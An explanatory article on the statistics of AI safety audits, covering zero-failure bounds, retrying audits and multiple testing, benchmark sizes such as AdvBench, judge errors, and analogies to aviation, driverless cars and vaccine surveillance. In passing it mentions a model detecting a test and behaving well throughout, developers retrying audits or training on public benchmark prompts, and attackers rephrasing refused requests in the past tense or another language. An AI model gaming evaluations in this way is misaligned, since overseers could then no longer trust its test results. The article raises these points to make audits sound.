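# False assurance from repeated small-sample safety audits: rare failures and the multiple testing problem

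## What passing or failing an audit tells you

In a safety audit, an auditor runs a set of trials on a system to decide whether it meets a stated safety limit. A trial may be one prompt and a language model's answer, one scan read by diagnostic software, or one attempt by an AI agent at a multi-step task. Auditors rely on samples because they cannot test every input a system will meet in use. By chance, a dangerous system can get through a short audit without a single failure, and a safe one can fail. The methods for calculating both risks are older than AI auditing, and much of the writing on them comes from medicine, where surgeons and drug regulators also have to decide what they can conclude from a run of good results. Audit results are harder to interpret when the failure is very rare, and when auditors repeat an audit or spread it over many systems and kinds of failure.

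Most of the arithmetic here uses one example, in which an auditor runs 100 independent trials on a system and passes it if none fails. The safety limit is one failure in 10,000 trials. At that limit, a model that answers a million prompts a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

The system's failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial ends in the failure of interest, given a stated way of drawing trials and a stated rule for scoring them. A model's failure rate on everyday questions differs from its rate on prompts from determined attackers. Results can also vary by chance on the same prompt, since a language model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by collecting 20 responses to each prompt under different random settings. A single response matched the majority verdict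 of the 20 only 92.5% of the time.

An audit gives a false pass when it passes a system whose failure rate is above the limit, and a false fail when it fails a system within the limit. The audit in the example is poor at catching bad systems. A system that fails 1 time in 100, a hundred times the limit, passes with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. False fails are rare, since even a system exactly at the limit fails the audit with probability 1%.

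### What a clean run rules out

If one trial is free of failure with probability 1 − p, then n independent trials are all free of failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. The upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, here 95%. For a run without failures, it is the rate at which so clean a run would have a probability of just 5%:

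(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 100 the bound is 2.95%. Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

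*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) suggests that surgeons were slow to adopt the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. They thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to recommend a technique based on one such series. The rule is a good approximation even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper bound of 15%, while the exact formula gives 14%.

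Solving the formula for the number of trials shows that an auditor needs 299 clean trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. The audit in the example is about 300 times too small for its own limit. A pass supports only the claim that the system fails less than about 3% of the time.

Auditors who accept less confidence need fewer trials. At 90% confidence the 3 in the rule becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of AI control policies without looking inside them, uses the 90% version and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5%. If one failure occurs in n trials, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to roughly 4.7/n, so an auditor who sees one failure needs about 47,400 trials in total to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or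 higher.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what was known before the audit. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the system either fails 1 time in 100 or sits at the limit of 1 in 10,000. After one pass, the probability that it is the bad system falls from 50% to 27%. If the bad system instead fails 1 time in 1,000, the same pass lowers that probability only from 50% to 48%.

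Some statisticians would want auditors to report this second kind of reasoning in full. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to treating a 95% bound as a cautious estimate and using it in later decisions, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative." *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that summing the bounds for several components gives a total more pessimistic than the 5% level implies. Both objections matter when someone must estimate a risk or compare two products. They matter less when the question is whether an audit was large enough to support a developer's claim, and the bound can answer that without anyone having to agree on a prior.

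### Repeating the audit

Small audits are cheap, so developers and auditors often run more than one. The value of repeating an audit depends on the rule for combining the results. The table gives the chances for four audits, each with 100 new trials.

| True failure rate | Passes one audit | Passes all four | Passes at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 5% | under 0.1% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 2% | 84% |
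| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Repetition helps if the auditor requires the system to pass all four audits. Four clean audits of an unchanged system provide the same evidence as one clean audit of 400 trials, and they lower the upper bound from 2.95% to 0.75%. A system that fails 1 time in 100 passes all four only 2% of the time. A system that fails 1 time in 1,000 still passes all four two times in three, although its failure rate is ten times the limit. Lowering the upper bound to the limit in the example would take about 300 clean audits of this size.

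If the developer may retry until the system passes and then report only the pass, repeating the audit makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. The system that fails 1 time in 100 then has an 84% chance of passing within four attempts. Even a system that fails 3 times in 100, which a single audit would stop 95% of the time, will more likely than not pass by the fifteenth attempt. An observer who starts with even odds and hears only that the system passed at least one of four audits should lower the probability that it is the less safe system from 50% to 46%, which is hardly enough to justify running the trials.

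Mahato and Dhungana (2026), in *ProxyGuard*, simulated the same process for tests of whether synthetic datasets can stand in for real ones. In each round, they tested a new candidate, just bad enough to be invalid, on 250 new records at the 5% level. At least one invalid candidate had passed in 3% of the simulations after one round, 27% after 10 rounds and 80% after 50. Each test was sound and used new data, so the error rate rose only because there were more chances to pass. Tests designed for repeated looks at the data, such as those that vaccine monitors use, can limit the total error rate, but they have somewhat less power to recognize a good candidate.

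The remedy for selective retrying is mostly record-keeping. Three failed audits and one pass, reported together, amount to at least three failures in 400 trials, and a system within the limit would produce that many only about once in 100,000 times. Drug manufacturers already follow a similar rule. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) tells them to investigate every laboratory result outside a drug's specification and to keep a written record, even when they reject the batch. They may not blame laboratory error unless an investigation clearly establishes it. Applied to AI, the rule would let an auditor discard a failed run because the scoring software had crashed, for example, but not because the failure looked like a fluke.

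A developer who repairs a system after it fails an audit has good reason to ask for another. But the repaired system is a different system, so clean trials of the old version do not automatically count towards the new one.

### Fresh items and independent trials

Another clean audit strengthens the evidence of safety only if it adds new information. Suppose that a model always fails on 1% of possible prompts and never on the others. If the auditor draws 100 prompts at random and runs the same 100 in four audits, the chance of passing all four is 37%, the same as for passing one, because the later audits repeat the first. With fresh prompts each time, it would be 2%. For real models, the chance with reused prompts is somewhere between these figures, because their answers to the same prompt vary. Reusing prompts is worse if the developer has seen them, because the developer can correct the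 model's responses to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

Reusing data also makes errors in separate tests more likely to occur together. *Data Gluttony* (2025) simulated medical studies in which one team compares patients' survival at one year and a later team uses the same data to compare survival at five years, with no true difference at either point. When the first test gave a false alarm, the second did too in 84.8% of cases, compared with about 5% expected on independent data. A second audit on old data can therefore seem to confirm the first while adding very little evidence.

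Trials within one audit can overlap in the same way. An auditor who writes ten scenarios and rewords each ten times has 100 prompts, but if the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, there are only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate across scenarios is 26% instead of 3%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a language model's repeated answers can't be assumed to be independent either. The result of the formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) doesn't show whether n overstates the evidence, so the auditor has to justify n from how the trials were produced.

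### Which error the 5% controls

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim the tester presumes true unless the data strongly contradict it. In a safety audit, that claim can be "the system is safe enough" or "the system is not safe enough." The usual 5% significance level caps the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. An auditor who presumes the system is safe enough therefore has at most a 5% chance of failing a safe system, but the 5% level doesn't limit the chance of passing an unsafe one. Presuming the system is not safe enough applies the 5% cap to false passes instead.

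The 100-trial audit is a respectable test of the presumption that a system is safe enough, because a system within the limit of 1 in 10,000 fails the audit at most 1% of the time, well under 5%. Its weakness is low power, which is the probability that a test detects a difference or an excess of a stated size when it exists. The power is 63% against a system that fails 1 time in 100 and under 10% against one that fails 1 time in 1,000. The same audit is worthless as a test of the presumption that a system is not safe enough, because a system just above the limit would pass 99% of the time. The auditor needs 29,956 clean trials to bring that figure down to 5%.

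An audit that presumes a system is dangerous can also fail developers whose systems meet the limit. If the auditor runs 29,956 trials and tolerates no failures, a system that fails 1 time in 20,000, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time. One that fails 1 time in 100,000 passes 74% of the time. To pass reliably, developers need either a system that fails far less often than the limit allows or a larger audit that tolerates a few failures.

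Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the auditor presumes that a company complies with a rule, too little evidence leaves that presumption in place, so the company gains nothing by supplying more data. Presuming noncompliance instead gives the company good reason to help make the audit large and informative. Cen and Alur say the choice should depend on context. For rare and severe failures, the case for presuming danger seems strong, if only because the company would otherwise benefit from keeping the audit small.

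They also warn against a common misreading of "statistically significant." A significance test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If an audit takes safety as its null hypothesis and finds nothing wrong, it has not shown safety at the 5% level or any other. Mahato and Dhungana avoid this mistake by allowing three verdicts on a dataset: validated, violation detected, and unresolved. By that standard, 100 trials without a failure are unresolved when the limit is 1 failure in 10,000.

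### Many tests at once

The chance of at least one false fail grows with the number of audits, just as the chance of a false pass does. An auditor who presumes safety and runs 513 trials on a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of seeing at least one failure, which makes this a test at the 5% level. If the auditor tests 20 such systems, all of them acceptable, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) uses the same formula to calculate a chance of over 99% for 100 tests. These figures assume that the tests are independent. If they are not, the chance for 20 tests can be anywhere from 5%, if all the false fails occur together, to 100%, if no two ever do.

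The probability of at least one false rejection among a group of tests is the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that controlling this rate is often too strict and proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. When every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal, because any rejection is then false. Otherwise the false discovery rate is no higher and can be much lower. Suppose an auditor tests 80 safe systems and 20 dangerous ones, with a 5% chance of failing each safe one and an 80% chance of failing each dangerous one. The auditor can expect to fail about 4 safe systems and 16 dangerous ones. The family-wise error rate is 98%, but only about a fifth of the systems that fail are safe.

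Benjamini and Hochberg reserve the family-wise error rate for cases where one false rejection is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, and recommend the false discovery rate for screening, where a second stage weeds out false leads. Which rate suits a safety audit depends on the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the system is safe, and an auditor uses failed tests to decide what to investigate next, some false failures are tolerable. But when a developer starts from the null hypothesis that the system is dangerous, and releases it because it passed all 20 tests, one false pass may be enough to release a dangerous system. Correcting for multiple tests matters a great deal when auditors compare many subgroups, as in New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, but it usually reduces the tests' power as well as the error rate.

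The upper bound also needs adjusting when an audit looks for several kinds of failure and finds only some of them. If the auditor counts any of 20 kinds as a failure and sees none in 100 trials, the ordinary 3% bound covers all of them together. Often, though, some kinds appear, and the auditor wants to know how common the unseen ones could still be. The simplest method replaces the 3 in the rule of three with the natural logarithm of M/0.05, where M is the number of kinds. For 20 kinds that is about 6, so after 100 trials an unseen kind could still occur at a rate of up to about 6%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) use this method as a benchmark in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. They derive tighter bounds, but caution that an auditor cannot simply set M to the number of kinds still unseen, because that number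 depends on the data.

Cen and Alur write that reusing data across AI audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees. Fresh, independent samples restore the guarantee for each audit, but on their own they don't control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate across the series. Cen and Alur add that the problem gets worse when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be, or when the results of earlier audits help decide whether to run another. Both conditions hold when a developer retests after every fail and stops at the first pass.

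## A clean run of 520 prompts

AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests, released in 2023 alongside an automated method for getting chatbots to comply with them. Suppose an auditor sends all 520 to a model and finds no harmful answer. The exact version of the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the model's failure rate for such requests. Whether that is reassuring depends on how rare the feared failure is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out this relationship with formulas that a reader can check on a calculator. Kaur, who works in the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, wrote the paper partly to answer critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. The formulas show that the critics are wrong about common failures but right about the rarest ones.

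### How far a clean sheet moves the odds

Kaur weighs two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at an unacceptable rate, p_u, or at a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. If the trials are independent, a run of n clean answers has probability (1 − p_u)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − p_s)^n under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

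By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the model is the worse one by Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because 50% is the most common reduction claimed in safety reports. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and an observer who began with even odds should still give the higher rate a probability of 44%. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability is 7%, so the clean run is strong evidence against the higher rate by most standards.

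For small rates, Λ is close to e^(−n(p_u − p_s)), so it depends on the difference between the numbers of failures expected under the two hypotheses. If the worse model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, we expect about five failures in 520 prompts, and a clean run would be surprising. If it fails on 1 in 1,000, we expect only about 0.5 failures, and a clean run is the most likely result under either hypothesis.

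A clean run of 520 prompts would be weak evidence even in an easier comparison than one between a failure rate and half that rate. Suppose the alternative to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 were a model that never fails. The likelihood ratio would be 0.59, so a clean run would lower a 50% probability that the model fails at that rate only to 37%.

### Where benchmarks run out

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers cannot raise the ceiling, because doing so adds no information about the model. For a clean benchmark result, the ceiling depends on the failure rate and on how many independent trials the tester can run.

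To find the number of prompts needed, the tester first chooses a target τ for the likelihood ratio. When p_s is half of p_u, the tester needs approximately n ≥ −2 ln τ / p_u clean prompts. Kaur bases τ on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. The regulator should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100, so τ is 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

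Solving the same formula for the rate gives the boundary below which a benchmark cannot certify safety to the chosen standard. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most a tester could feasibly run. A clean run of that size can halve the odds of danger only if the unacceptable rate is above roughly 1 in 72,000, and can cut them a hundredfold only if it is above about 1 in 11,000. The largest benchmark Kaur considers feasible could therefore just barely test a safety limit of 1 in 10,000 to the hundredfold standard, but the largest of the eight public suites in Kaur's review has only 2,100 items. Kaur does not claim that the rates for help with biological or chemical weapons fall below the boundary, because nobody has measured them well. If they do, Kaur says, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and use other evidence to argue for safety.

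The figure of 100,000 trials is a debatable assumption about budgets. For short prompts with automatic scoring, ten million trials may be feasible, and the 1 in 72,000 would become 1 in 7.2 million. For day-long agent tasks, or answers that only a virologist can score, 100,000 is far too optimistic.

Making each trial more informative may be a better way to cross the boundary. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break an unsafe model in 90% of its campaigns and a safe one in only 10%. One campaign that ends without a break then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, by Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark needs roughly 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the same team would break safe models 85% of the time, the ratio for one campaign is only 0.67. Red teams usually publish an attack's success rate, which cannot distinguish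 these two cases.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure how often a team breaks unsafe models, the developer needs a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their teams break them. Estimating how often the team would break a model that is in fact acceptable is even harder.

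### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

It seems obvious that one harmful answer should count for more than hundreds of harmless ones. Kaur shows that this is true only for rare failures. The probability of exactly one failure in n trials is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the likelihood ratio for that result is

(p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n−1).

When p_u is twice p_s, the failure doubles the odds that the model has the higher failure rate, and the 519 clean answers lower them. The table shows the resulting probability for an observer who started at 50%.

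| Higher rate (the alternative is half of it) | After no failures in 520 | After one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean run provides almost no evidence, while a single failure noticeably changes the observer's beliefs. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. At about 1 in 375, a single failure favors neither hypothesis. Above that rate, it favors the safer one, because the worse model would be expected to fail more than once.

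Kaur calculates that when the rate is 1 in 100, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate both results are evidence of safety. A clean run outweighs a failure that is evidence against safety only when the rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. This range depends on the size of the benchmark. With 100,000 prompts, its lower end, where the two results carry equal weight, falls to about 1 in 144,000.

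A failure that testers can reproduce is also evidence that the model can produce the harmful output at all. If the testing procedure wrongly reports such an output 1 time in 100, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by about 100. A clean run barely changes those odds, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually have a clean run too. Kaur warns against comparing the 100 with the 0.77 to make benchmarks look weak, since the 100 concerns what the model can do and the 0.77 concerns how often it does it.

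### Certifying one model and comparing two

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the old one. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests, "safer than its predecessor" means that the model scored better on evaluations someone built, and the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Their soundness depends partly on sample size, and showing that one model is safer than another takes far more trials than showing that a single model's failure rate is low enough.

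When two models fail at rates p₁ and p₂, and the auditor tests each on its own n prompts, the number needed for 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 6.18 comes from the significance level and the power. If the old model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and the new one on 1 in 200, the comparison requires about 3,679 prompts per model, which is Kaur's figure. If both failure rates are ten times lower, it requires about 37,000 per model.

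Kaur simulated this comparison for the eight public suites, assuming that a real improvement halved a failure rate of 1%. None reached 80% power. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100 questions. AdvBench had 22.6%, so an auditor using it would miss a real halving of the failure rate more than three times in four. Kaur acknowledges that neither XSTest nor SafetyBench measures how often a model gives harmful answers, because XSTest uses safe prompts to find models that refuse too much and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The percentages describe what a test of each size could detect at the assumed failure rate.

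The same suites are much better for certification. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, though none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

Kaur's simulation draws the two models' failures independently, so it may understate what a careful auditor can detect. An auditor can give both models the same prompts and look only at those on which the results differ, which helps if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also fails on, about 1,350 prompts would be enough to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which is still far more than the 520 in AdvBench.

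*PresenceBench* (2026), a study of whether language models adapt to a user's state, illustrates how little a small comparison can settle. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 answers produced under the policy the study considered correct, against 1 of 72 from the unmodified setup. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, and the p-value rose from 0.116 to 0.579 after correction for the other safety comparisons. The study sensibly treats the imbalance as a lead to follow up and claims no effect on safety in either direction.

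### How many trials are there in 520 prompts?

Every figure above assumes 520 independent trials, but benchmark writers often paraphrase a modest number of templates, and reworded prompts provide less information than independent ones. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to 274 independent ones if families average 10 prompts, and to 153 if they average 25.

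Kaur calls this correction rough and recommends modeling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each family has its own failure rate. For a run without failures, the direct model raises the upper bound somewhat less than the correction does, from 0.57% to about 0.8% for families of 10 and about 1.2% for families of 25. These correlations are Kaur's illustrations, and the true one for AdvBench could be much higher or lower. The problem would be far worse if a model detected the test and behaved well throughout, because all 520 answers would then reflect one fact about the model, and adding prompts would not help.

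The failure rate also depends on whether the auditor counts prompts or responses. In 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Kaur points out that the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The failure rate per prompt is about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents gave enough information to judge how much the trials overlapped.

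Sampling each prompt more often reveals failures that a single pass misses. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, collected 100 answers to each prompt at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. About 5.5% of the answers were failures at temperature zero, where many users would expect the same answer every time, and 7.6% at temperature one. A prompt with a 5.5% failure rate yields three clean answers 84% of the time, so an evaluator who samples two or three answers will usually see no failures. The extra answers give information only about the prompts in the sample.

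An expert attacker who sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages form a single attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formulas in their own favor by counting each message as a separate trial.

### Attack prompts and real use

A run with no failures bounds the failure rate on prompts drawn the same way as the benchmark's. It places no mathematical limit on the failure rate in use, because the model could fail constantly on a kind of request that the benchmark lacks. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) makes the general point with an example from biology. A model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

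To measure how far benchmarks differ from ordinary use, Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar suite of 400 prompts, with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were between 3.1 and 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. This difference is expected, because most people do not ask chatbots for dangerous instructions. For severe harm, a comparison with real attackers' requests would matter more, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

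Because of this mismatch, the benchmark can overstate or understate the risk. Most users never send anything like an AdvBench prompt, so a failure rate of 0.5% on the benchmark could correspond to a far lower rate across all use. But a determined attacker will rephrase a refused request, and a model that refuses all 520 prompts may comply when the same request is put in the past tense or in another language. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so a developer may have trained a model to refuse its specific prompts.

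### When the judge makes mistakes

Auditors who run thousands of trials usually use another language model to score the answers, and its errors also limit what the audit can show. Suppose this automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the model being audited truly fails 1 time in 10,000. The judge then produces about 100 false flags for each true failure. An audit needs 29,956 trials to support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, and in that many trials the judge would flag roughly 300 harmless answers. Even with only 520 prompts, a perfectly safe model would have about a 0.5% chance of receiving no flags.

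Human reviewers can catch false alarms by rechecking everything the judge flags, but this takes extra work and doesn't find the failures the judge misses. If the judge misses half of them, a clean run of 520 supports an upper bound of 1.15% instead of 0.57%, and the auditor can't learn the miss rate from the clean run. The auditor can estimate it by giving the judge answers already known to be harmful and counting how many it catches. Loosening the judge's criteria so that it catches more is a partial solution at best, since it generally raises the number of false flags and may change what counts as a failure.

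Disagreement between human raters also limits how rare a failure an audit can reliably measure. The raters in *PresenceBench* agreed on 99.72% of their safety ratings, with one disagreement in 360 cases. That is excellent agreement, but 1 in 360 is still almost 28 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate of disagreement, disputes about what counts as a failure could easily outnumber the failures, however many trials the auditor runs.

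### Two misleading zeros

Two experiments from 2026, in which the true rate was known, show how a count of zero can mislead. In the first, Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, gave three small open models a repetitive task with a software tool and set the tool to fail at random, at eight rates from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000. Mao expected the models to explain a failure more fully as failures became rarer, until their explanations collapsed.

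At the three lowest failure rates the tool never failed, which left no failures to explain in 90 of the study's 240 combinations of conditions. A table of these results would have shown explanations disappearing when failures were rare, much as the hypothesis predicted. Mao checked the counts, traced the missing explanations to the number of trials, and ran a second experiment that forced a failure at those rates. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations leveled off at 17 to 19 words, down from a peak of 28.

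The other zero came from a program whose chance of success can be calculated. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, Anand, Wang and Du (2026) built an eight-step workflow in which four steps had to come before the other four. To check the workflow, they ran a scheduler that put the steps in random order. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 576 are valid, so the scheduler had a 1/70 chance of success, or about 1.43%, on each run. It failed in all 256 runs.

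A result like that has a probability of about 2.5%. If the successes had been safety failures, an auditor applying the usual formula would have wrongly reported, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 1.16%. The formula allows for such errors up to 5% of the time, so an occasional one is to be expected in a study that reports many such cells. Anand and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by resampling their data, which worked less well. Because every run at this setting had failed, every resampled run failed too, and the interval for the scheduler's average success across settings shrank to a single point. An auditor who resamples a clean benchmark in this way will get an upper bound of zero on the failure rate, even though a clean run doesn't rule out rare failures.

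### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same limit decades before chatbots existed. A common target for critical flight-control software is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets this target. By the rule of three, the test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running on 1,000 machines. They also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because that assumes the programs fail independently, and showing independence would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

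Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a system has run for some period without failing, an observer who knows little else about it should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Showing safety through testing is less impractical for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

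Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, passed 100 million miles in 2025. Human drivers average about one death over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a one-in-three chance of covering it without any. That is enough driving to learn a good deal about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. Supporting a claim about deaths would take several hundred million miles on comparable roads, with software that does not change too much over that distance.

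An operator can get the missing exposure from use, by starting small, watching for failures and expanding only while none appear. By the rule of three, after n uses without a failure, the next n should bring no more than about three failures on average. Doubling the exposure at each stage therefore keeps the likely damage small, and the operator never has to prove that the system is safe.

A popular language model that answers a million prompts a day passes 29,956 uses in about 43 minutes. Counting its failures is much harder. Nobody scores most of the answers, and if the judge with the 1% error rate scored them all, it would raise 10,000 false flags a day alongside about 100 true failures. Staged release also assumes that society can absorb the first few failures. That assumption may be reasonable for bad medical advice that a doctor later corrects, but staged release is a poor plan for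 a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because one failure may be too many.

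## Weekly checks for rare vaccine side effects

Vaccines also reach the public before anyone can rule out rare harms. The last trials before approval usually enroll 5,000 to 10,000 people, as Leite (2018) notes in a doctoral thesis on vaccine monitoring. If 10,000 people receive a vaccine and none suffers a given injury, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three. Rarer side effects are found only after approval, when millions of people, many of them healthy children, have had the vaccine.

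The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health care organizations that has worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1990, does much of the searching for rare vaccine side effects in the United States. In 2005, the network launched a system that uses new medical data every week, according to its *Rapid Cycle Analysis (RCA)*. Analysts compare the number of adverse events among vaccinated people with the number they would expect if the vaccine had no effect. Weekly checks can reveal a problem months before a conventional study would, but repeating the check so often also makes a false alarm by chance more likely.

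### Why looking again raises the error

A look is one inspection of accumulating data at which an analyst could make a decision. Suppose a vaccine is harmless, and the analyst tests all the data so far at each look and raises an alarm at the first result significant at the 5% level. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the chance of a false alarm when data arrive in equal batches. It is about 14% over 5 looks, 19% over 10, and 37% over 100, which is about two years of weekly checks. An analyst who never stops looking is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

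Ten separate tests on fresh data would have a higher chance of a false alarm, 40%, than ten looks at the same growing record. Successive looks share most of their data, so a record that seems harmless at the ninth look usually still seems harmless at the tenth.

### Rationing the permitted error

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% brings the overall error rate back to 5%. Pocock's 1977 boundary also uses a constant threshold. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary is almost impossible to cross at first and loosens as data accumulate. The table gives the significance level that each boundary requires over five evenly spaced looks.

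| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Both boundaries keep the overall error at 5%. Clinical trials often use the O'Brien–Fleming boundary because its last test is nearly as powerful as a single test at the 5% level. Speed matters more for vaccines already in use, because a slow signal affects everyone who is offered the vaccine in the meantime, not just the participants in a trial (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015, *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*).

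The original designs of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming also require the analyst to fix the number of looks and space them evenly. In 1983, Lan and DeMets introduced a more flexible method called alpha spending. Alpha is the permitted chance of a false alarm, here 5%, and the analyst decides beforehand how much of it to spend by each stage of data collection. Under the simplest rule, the share spent equals the share of the planned data collected so far. If the first look comes at 20% of the data, the analyst sets the threshold so that a harmless vaccine would cross it 1% of the time. If the second look comes at 50%, the total may rise to 2.5%, so the new threshold allows a further 1.5% chance of a first crossing. Later looks share the remaining 2.5%. The analyst can add or move looks as long as the results so far do not influence the timing.

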